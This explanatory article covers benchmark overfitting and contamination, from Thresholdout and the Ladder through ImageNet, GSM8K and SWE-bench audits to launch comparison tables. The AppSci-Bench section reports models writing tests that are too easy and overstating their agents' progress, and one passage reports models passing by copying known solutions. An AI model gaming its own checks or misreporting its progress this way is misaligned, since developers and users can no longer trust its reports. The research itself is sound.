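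4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and takes one unit from a budget *B*.
5. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

As long as the model does equally well on the training and holdout sets, the analyst learns only that the training score is about right. The holdout set reveals more only when the analyst has overfitted to the training set.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the truth until the budget *B* runs out, however the analyst chooses the questions. The number of holdout items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, as it does for questions chosen in advance, and roughly with the square root of *B*. The proof doesn't require the first set to be training data, so a developer could use its development set as the first set and a private set as the holdout.

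With the constants in the proof, the guarantee requires about 70 million holdout items for 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their own experiment and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use.

In the experiment, each record had 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The training set and the holdout set each had 10,000 records. The analyst looked for numbers correlated with the label in both sets, took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set and combined them into a classifier (a program that predicts the label). The classifier was right on over 63% of the records in both sets, but on only about 50% of new records. The holdout set couldn't be used to detect the problem because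 the analyst had already used it to choose the numbers.

When the analyst had to use Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the 4-point threshold of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 numbers were weakly related to the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier. Thresholdout therefore prevented false discoveries while still allowing a real one, but the experiments used artificial data and settings that the proof doesn't cover.

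### The Ladder

Dwork and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can accurately answer many more than *n*² arbitrary adaptive questions. Thresholdout gets around this limit by counting only the questions on which the analyst has overfitted. Blum and Hardt get around it by guaranteeing less, because a leaderboard needs to show the best result so far but not the exact score of every failed attempt.

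Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a step size η, for instance 1 point:

1. Score the new submission on the test items.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than η, report its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

When a participant tries the coin-flip attack, a few lucky answer sheets raise the best score at first. After that, nearly every sheet gets the same reply, so the participant learns almost nothing about the answer key.

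The guarantee comes from counting the sequences of reported scores a participant could see. Scores run from 0 to 100%, so with a step of 1 point the reported best can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This leaves far fewer possible sequences than when every score is visible. Blum and Hardt prove that the gap between the reported best and the true best is, with high probability, at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). The number of submissions, *k*, now appears only inside a logarithm. Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many test items, *n*, rather than the four times a square root would require. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

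A second version of the Ladder has no fixed step and reports a submission if its lead over the previous best is larger than one paired standard error. In the earlier example of a paired test on 500 items, the standard error was 1.4 points, so the Ladder would report a 2-point lead and ignore a 1-point lead. An equally good version would pass this lenient test about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt describe the test as a rule of thumb because adaptive choices break the assumptions behind it.

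In their simulation, this version showed only a small bias under an attack adapted to exploit it. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photos. A few neighbouring entries in the top ten changed places, but the differences between the two leaderboards weren't statistically significant. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound. The evidence that it protects rankings from overfitting comes from the proof and the simulation.

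The Ladder hides small improvements even when they are real, so a developer would have to make several before seeing any change. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

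### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Overfitting through reuse does occur. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest with close to 2,000 participants on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The team that led the public leaderboard came eighth in the final ranking. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its results had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data.

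Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same had happened to whole research fields. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they made new tests for two image benchmarks: CIFAR-10, in which a model sorts small pictures into ten classes, and ImageNet, in which it sorts photographs into a thousand. Researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues took new images from the original sources, followed the original instructions for checking them, and tested a wide range of published models on them.

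| Benchmark | Model | Original score | New score | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Older method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model scored lower on the new tests, and chance could account for only about a point of the drop. Either researchers had adapted their models to the old images, or the new images were harder. Later models lost the least, but they should have lost the most if adaptation were the main cause, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. Each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

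Scores near 100% have little room to differ, and a harder test spreads them out again, so the figures of 1.1 and 1.7 don't mean that later models were less overfitted than earlier ones. To correct for this, Recht and colleagues also converted each percentage into a position on the bell curve. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and the older method in the table both fell by about 0.45 standard deviations, as expected if the new images were simply harder for every model.

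Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test's difficulty can change. Paid workers had picked out the images that belonged to each class, and the researchers built three ImageNet tests from the same pool according to how many workers had picked each image. All three contained correctly labelled photographs, but compared with the original test, average scores fell by 12 points on one, fell by 3 on another and rose by 2 on the one with the most frequently picked images. The images in the hardest test had been picked slightly more often than those in the original, so differences in how often workers picked the images don't fully account for the 12-point drop.

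Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Testing for that would have required new images exactly as difficult as the originals. Kaggle's competitions come much closer to equal difficulty, because the site usually splits one set of items at random into a public and a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

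Of these, 34 measured plain accuracy. In all but five, the average gap between public and private scores was within about 2 points and was as likely to be negative as positive. One of the five hadn't split its items at random. The other four had very small test sets, including one with 90 public items and one with about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. In two of the four largest competitions, the top tenth of submissions had gaps of about a point, but in opposite directions. Some gaps were larger than chance alone would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but it usually amounted to less than a point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

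Participants also had a reason to avoid overfitting to the public leaderboard, since only the private score counted for the prize. A company that announces its score on a public benchmark faces no second, private test. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, uses the private leaderboards because some past entries had overfitted to the public ones.

### Why the damage was small

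Blum and Hardt suggested one reason in advance. If researchers ignore small differences and build only on results that clearly beat the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that researchers could have overfitted only with models they were able to build. Nearly all of them trained similar networks by similar methods on the same training images, which left them far less freedom than choosing each answer directly.

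Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar such models' results are. Across 66 ImageNet models, an average pair was either both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. With an average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 between whether one model is right on an image and whether the other is. By the formula given earlier, this correlation removes over a third of the inflation from choosing the highest score.

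Besides the similarity between models, the size of ImageNet's test set seems to explain much of its durability. The set has 50,000 images, and Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test 257,397 models on it, if they chose the models in advance, and have 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. It rises to around 100 million if one also assumes that all models get the easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest, which Mania and colleagues say is only roughly true. These calculations don't directly cover models chosen in response to earlier scores.

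They also cite Feldman and colleagues, who found evidence that having many possible answers makes overfitting harder. In the coin-flip attack, a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, but with a thousand classes it rules out only one possibility. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one explanation over another, and Mania and colleagues think that several probably apply at once.

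### Hardt's view, and what applies to language models

Moritz Hardt helped design Thresholdout and the Ladder, and co-authored the Kaggle and similarity studies. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the article, he believes they are fundamentally broken but can be repaired.

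In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) discusses the usual complaints about benchmarks: competition spoils a measure, researchers overfit to their tests, and results often transfer poorly to the real world. Researchers still depend on benchmarks so heavily that he calls the practice an "iron rule", according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). A new method has to beat the best existing score before others take it seriously. Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, and that the scores themselves matter less.

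In the ImageNet study, the best model classified 83% of the original test photographs correctly but scored 11 points lower on new ones, while the ranking of the models barely changed. A developer choosing between two versions mainly needs the ranking, so a benchmark can remain useful for that choice even after its scores have become misleading for a release decision that requires a particular score.

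Rankings of language models may not be as robust. Hardt describes the classic benchmark as one where researchers may do anything they like with the training set and compete on the test set. On ImageNet, everyone trained on the same images, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data and usually keep them private. One model can therefore rank above another because its developer prepared it for that kind of test, or because test items leaked into its training data. The argument that researchers had little freedom in what they could build is also weaker when the training data can change from one model version to the next.

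Similarity probably carries over, at least within one company, because successive versions of a model share most of their training. Whether a team builds only on clear improvements depends on the developer. A team that looks at the scores of every checkpoint and data mixture gets much more information than the Ladder would give it.

The largest difference may be test size. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, SWE-Bench Pro V2 has 642 tasks and AIME 2024 has 30 problems, all far below the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. On 198 questions, the score of a model that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of 3.3 points. If a developer chooses the best of 20 equally good versions whose marks have a correlation of 0.79, the chosen version's score will be about 2.8 points too high on average, even without adaptive reuse. Averaging repeated answers to each question would remove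 only part of this inflation.

Regularly replacing the questions limits how long developers can adapt to them. Some researchers have also proposed dynamic benchmarks, in which people keep adding questions that the latest models get wrong, so the test gets harder as models improve. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by Hardt's group that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

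## How much overfitting has been found in language models

A language model's score may fail to carry over to new uses because of selection among versions, contamination, or training on other material that resembles the test items, such as thousands of similar questions in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this last practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

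| Cause | Where the score stops carrying over | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among versions | New items of the same kind | On new items, the chosen version drops by more than versions the developer picked without looking at scores |
| Contamination | New items, and often old items in new wording | Test items turn up in the training data, or the model can complete an item from its first half |
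| Training on the test task | Other formats and other uses of the same ability | The model's lead disappears when its rivals get the same practice, or when the questions come in another format |

A new set of questions in the old format can reveal selection or contamination, but it usually won't reveal training on the test task, because practice with the format helps just as much on the new questions.

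### A fresh copy of GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a private set of new problems designed to match it. For each new problem, a writer at the data company Scale AI looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote one that needed the same number of steps, without help from any language model. A second person solved the problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check. The team then removed 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

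The comparison is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers tested this in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on text from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both sets.

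The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever its size, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did about equally well on both sets. A pattern across a family is better evidence of overfitting than a drop in one model, because one model's scores can differ by chance. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, and for a model that is right 70% of the time, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. About one in twenty such models would show a gap of more than 3.6 points in either direction even with no overfitting.

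To test whether contamination was the cause, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models usually assign more to text they have trained on. Models with higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and some models didn't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted, assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model, trained on synthetic data, to reward correct reasoning steps, and these rewards may have passed on GSM8K's solutions without the questions. Llemma's public training data include a few GSM8K problems, yet it showed hardly any gap. They conclude that leaked items are only part of the explanation. The rest may come from training data that resemble GSM8K, or from choosing checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

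Overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2 solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters, even though its score was 6 points lower than on GSM8K. A model with no gap may still have been trained on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns the arithmetic and can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

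### Small changes to known problems

MATH is a harder benchmark of competition problems. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the hardest MATH problems, 164 from the training part and 115 from the test part. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each. The simple variant usually changes a number, and the original method still solves it. The hard variant looks just as similar to the original, but the original method no longer works. Both variants have new answers, so a memorised answer is always wrong.

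| Model | Original problems | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

All 18 models did much worse on the hard variants, but those variants require more mathematics by design, so the drop alone is not evidence of memorisation. The models' mistakes are more informative. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they were sitting together is 1/12. The hard variant puts the three in order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem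 and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues manually checked 20 errors and estimate that memorisation caused about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but these figures are rough because the sample is so small.

The simple variants are a better test of memorisation, and on these the models lost accuracy mainly on problems from the training part. MetaMath 13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On problems from the test part, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple variants. This pattern would be expected from a model that had memorised training problems and never seen the test problems. Three larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost 5 to 7 points on simple variants of test problems, but with 115 problems that is only six to eight answers.

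Before attributing a gap between old and new items to overfitting, a tester therefore has to rule out chance and a difference in difficulty. Models that cannot have seen the old items are a control for difficulty. If their scores drop as much as the others', the new items are harder, as the new ImageNet photographs probably were. Even if a gap remains after these checks, its cause is still uncertain, because selection and contamination can both produce it.

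### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied training on the test task by changing the models' preparation instead of the questions. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because reports on later models began to describe practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into early training. They then fitted the formula

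*A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used for training, *c* is the point where models start to beat guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, whose lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks. To check that such training could have created the lead, the researchers trained copies of the older models once on the same material. The copies scored about 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Further training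 of both the copies and the originals removed the difference.

Contamination could have produced the same lead if newer models had seen more leaked questions. To test this, the researchers used ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at the multiple-choice format. On MMLU, the lead almost disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options.

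The ranking of the models changed too. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models for the same amount of computation, and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Unequal preparation alone had made the original ranking misleading, without any change in the questions. On ImageNet, by contrast, rankings stayed reliable even though scores fell on new images.

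Equal preparation shows how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of practice. Someone who wants to use a model as it comes needs a different comparison, because the practice its developer has already provided is a real advantage to that user. The researchers compare such practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and don't call it cheating. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, the organisers didn't ban the training, and other athletes took it up.

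The same reasoning applies to Lambert's defence of training on the questions that MATH and GSM8K provide for that purpose. These questions don't reveal the test answers, and MetaMath's results suggest that memorising the questions doesn't by itself raise the test score. But after such training the score reflects preparation as well as ability, so comparing it with an unprepared model's score is misleading. The developer also loses a way to check whether its model has improved at mathematics in general. Lambert's condition, that the developer stop using the benchmark to track progress, deals with the second problem, but it doesn't help readers if the developer still publishes the score beside its rivals' scores.

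### Looking for leaked items

A developer can search its own training data for benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The developers looked for identical stretches of text, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks with the same meaning in different words. All three searches are manageable for a small collection of tasks, but comparing meanings across trillions of words of web text takes a lot of computation, and exact matching alone will miss paraphrases and translations.

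Outsiders seldom have a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its answers. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two benchmarks of short programs. Models did far better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32 to 62.5%. Contamination could explain the gaps, but problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

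In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test. They showed a model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it wrote the rest word for word. The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
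| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, many of which it could not have understood without the missing part. Both models failed to complete the two sets of problems published after Qwen's release, so skill at guessing how a problem will end is unlikely to explain the result. A second model is still needed for comparison, because a short ending can be easy to guess. Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems when Wu and colleagues showed it 80% of each one. The result for Minerva Math, which is older than Qwen, shows that a benchmark can be public for years without a model memorising it.

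Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, show how much contamination can raise a score. They trained very small models on the public test items of HELM-lite, a collection of ten tests from Stanford University. A model with 69 million parameters, trained on the MMLU items, scored 89.7% on them, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 80.9%. The small model scored below 3% on the other nine tests. When they trained the same model on nine of the tests, it beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine but got 0% on OpenBookQA, the one they had left out.

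Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they built a worst case on purpose, and their results can't be used to estimate how much contamination real models have. No developer could sell a model like theirs. It scored 0% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, which means it hadn't learned to answer in the right form. Contamination is harder to notice in a capable model because the model also does reasonably well on new items.

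### Gains from random rewards

Developers often train models on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer then gets a value that compares its reward with the group's:

*advantage = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r*

Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One would expect a model to learn nothing from random rewards, because they give every answer an average advantage of zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the same training did little for Llama and OLMo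 2 or made them worse, and that most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to contamination combined with a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm limits how far it will move the probability of a token, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, but a token with a probability of 0.85 can reach only the lower one, because its upper limit is 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. Corrections at the lower limit push this second token's probability up, and there are none at the upper limit to push it down. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already considers likely, which will be the correct answers to MATH-500 if it has memorised them.

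To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with random numbers, which Qwen could not have seen. They trained the model on 700 problems of either 5 or 10 steps and tested it on 300 others. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, changed slightly and erratically with random rewards, and collapsed quickly with rewards for wrong answers. They conclude that Qwen's skill at mathematics can't explain the gain on MATH-500, since the same skill should have helped here. But long calculations with decimals differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. The correct reward also differed, because it gave partial credit for answers close to the right one.

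They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the prompt. Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat template than without it. Training mostly brought their scores back up to the level they had reached without the template, so the low starting point made the training look more effective than it was.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject contamination as a full explanation because they saw similar gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They also calculate that the limits on each update are too weak to teach the model anything directly. They argue that the limits make its answers less varied, which sometimes helps a model that is already strong. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training models with random rewards on "questions" that were strings of random tokens. The effects differed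 sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and the pattern was similar in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The training prompts contained no benchmark problem, which suggests that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has.

These findings are compatible with a large role for contamination in Qwen's case, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who compared training methods only by Qwen's score on MATH-500 would have judged marking by coin toss nearly three quarters as effective as correct marking. Contamination can therefore mislead developers in internal evaluation as well as readers of public tables, even when the developers compare two versions of the same model under identical conditions.

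### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Like SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench uses hidden tests. Its tasks are real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Many of the original tasks were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. For the next year and a half, AI companies used it as the main measure of programming ability in their launch announcements.

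By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes, the company took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

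- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task didn't mention. One task asked for type hints in a diagram, but the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, while its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

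OpenAI audited the tasks that were hardest for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record at the time. The 362 tasks outside the audit may have faults too, including tests that are too lenient.

Some models could pass the faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that was not in the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project, Django, had added this parameter around version 4.1, and concluded that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

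OpenAI then looked for leaked solutions in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized, adjusting its prompts along the way. GPT-5 was given the solution, so a separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. Gemini reproduced details of the description and the repair, including line numbers, from a task's identification number alone. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change for another task. All three had clearly been trained on some of the benchmark. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so the post doesn't show how much contamination raised any model's score.

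On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same search for leaked solutions had found fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model could produce a complete repair from memory. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the old tasks, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

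OpenAI also audited the replacement, Pro, after the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents and researchers judged 200 tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro, in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. A model might pass a broken task because the tests were too lenient, because it guessed the missing requirements or because it remembered the solution.

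Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped Pro after some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Ganhotra points out that developers knew of the risk. When GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026, a note next to its Pro score mentioned evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to come with an audit trail. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing, while Dan and colleagues try to repair the existing ones in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

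### How open developers check themselves

Outsiders had to infer most of this from the models' behaviour. A developer can guard against selection much more easily by setting some benchmarks aside, and Ai2 has published how it does this. For Tülu 3, its 2024 method for turning a base model into an assistant, Ai2 used one suite of benchmarks to make decisions during development and a second, unseen suite to evaluate the finished models. The two suites cover similar abilities with different tests. For example, the development suite included IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, and the unseen suite included a counterpart with new kinds of instructions.

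Ai2's models and other developers' models all scored far lower on those new instructions than on IFEval. This suggests that developers had trained their models for IFEval's short list of instruction types, but the new instructions may also be harder. The same problem applies to the four benchmarks that Ai2 held out for the Olmo 3 base models. A held-out benchmark can be harder or easier than the development benchmarks, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure overfitting. It is more useful to check whether a model that leads its rivals on the development suite also leads on the held-out one, or whether a change that raised the first score also raised the second. OLMo 2 did well by that standard, since its gains largely carried over to the held-out benchmarks.

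### Agents that improve against their own tests

Language models now do some of this development work themselves, and they also overestimate their progress. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had seven models build software agents for tasks such as checking invoices or rebooking flights. Each model had to question a simulated customer, build the agent, write its own tests and keep the changes that raised the agent's score on them. The researchers then ran the finished agents on held-out cases.

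In 86 of 132 attempts, the builder reached a nearly perfect score on its own tests, and in 26 of these it did so before making any improvements. The tests were often too easy and had a median of only 7.5 cases. On a test with eight cases, one more correct answer raises the score by 12.5 points.

For Claude Opus 4.8, Srivastava and colleagues also measured the held-out score after each of 24 rounds of changes. From the first version to the last, the average gain was 16.9 points on the model's own tests and 3.2 points on the held-out cases. On the airline task, the gains were 37.4 and 6.0 points. The one round on the invoice task raised the score on the model's own tests by 54.9 points without changing the held-out score. The model's tests were still of some use, since the two scores moved in the same direction in 10 of the 11 cases where both changed. But in 6 of the 24 rounds, the score on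 the model's own tests rose while the held-out score stayed flat.

Contamination can't explain these gaps, because the held-out cases were new and the model had just written the other tests itself. The gaps probably come partly from selection on so few cases and partly from tests that left out much of what the customer needed. The researchers also compared attempts with and without the improvement step, using three models and 252 attempts in total, and found no detectable difference in the held-out scores. With only three attempts per condition on each task, they could have missed a moderate effect. For Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' own harness, the estimated effect of the improvement step was −9.4 points (95% range −21.0 to +2.2).

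## Why published comparison tables are hard to reproduce

Companies usually announce a language model with a table comparing its scores with its rivals'. Any of these scores may be too high because of selection among versions or leaked test items. A separate problem is that scores in the same row often come from different tests, run by different people under different conditions, although the row is labeled only with the benchmark's name.

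### Where the numbers in a table come from

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement from September 2026, compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and with models from Anthropic and Google. The scores have at least five different origins:

| Who produced the score | Example |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, testing its own model | GPT-6 Astra's 74.1% on DeepSWE, a programming test |
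| OpenAI, testing a rival's model | Claude Fable 5.1's 58.1% on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks |
| The rival | Claude Fable 5.1's 84.3% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design |
| The makers of the benchmark | Claude Opus 5's 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer |
| An independent firm | Every model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |

Footnotes give the source for some cells, but most cells have no footnote. Other companies mix their sources too. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash states that rivals' scores come from their developers unless otherwise noted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 generally takes rivals' scores from developers' publications or public leaderboards, but Anthropic ran some of the tests itself.

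Readers can sometimes work out where an unmarked number came from. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, noticed that OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, has the same three Claude scores as Anthropic's table (65.0, 63.8 and 63.6). He found another match in the row for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where he quotes 42.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 52.3 for Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI's page gives 44.5 and 52.6, and the 44.5 matches the benchmark's public leaderboard. If Marie copied the table correctly, OpenAI changed the table after the launch.

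Marie objects that companies treat the models in a comparison unequally. The new model may get a fresh test, the latest harness, the highest reasoning setting and a search for the best configuration, while its rivals may get older scores from less favourable runs. He doesn't object to companies quoting each other's results, since a rival's own published score can be fairer than a new run by someone who doesn't know how to set up the model.

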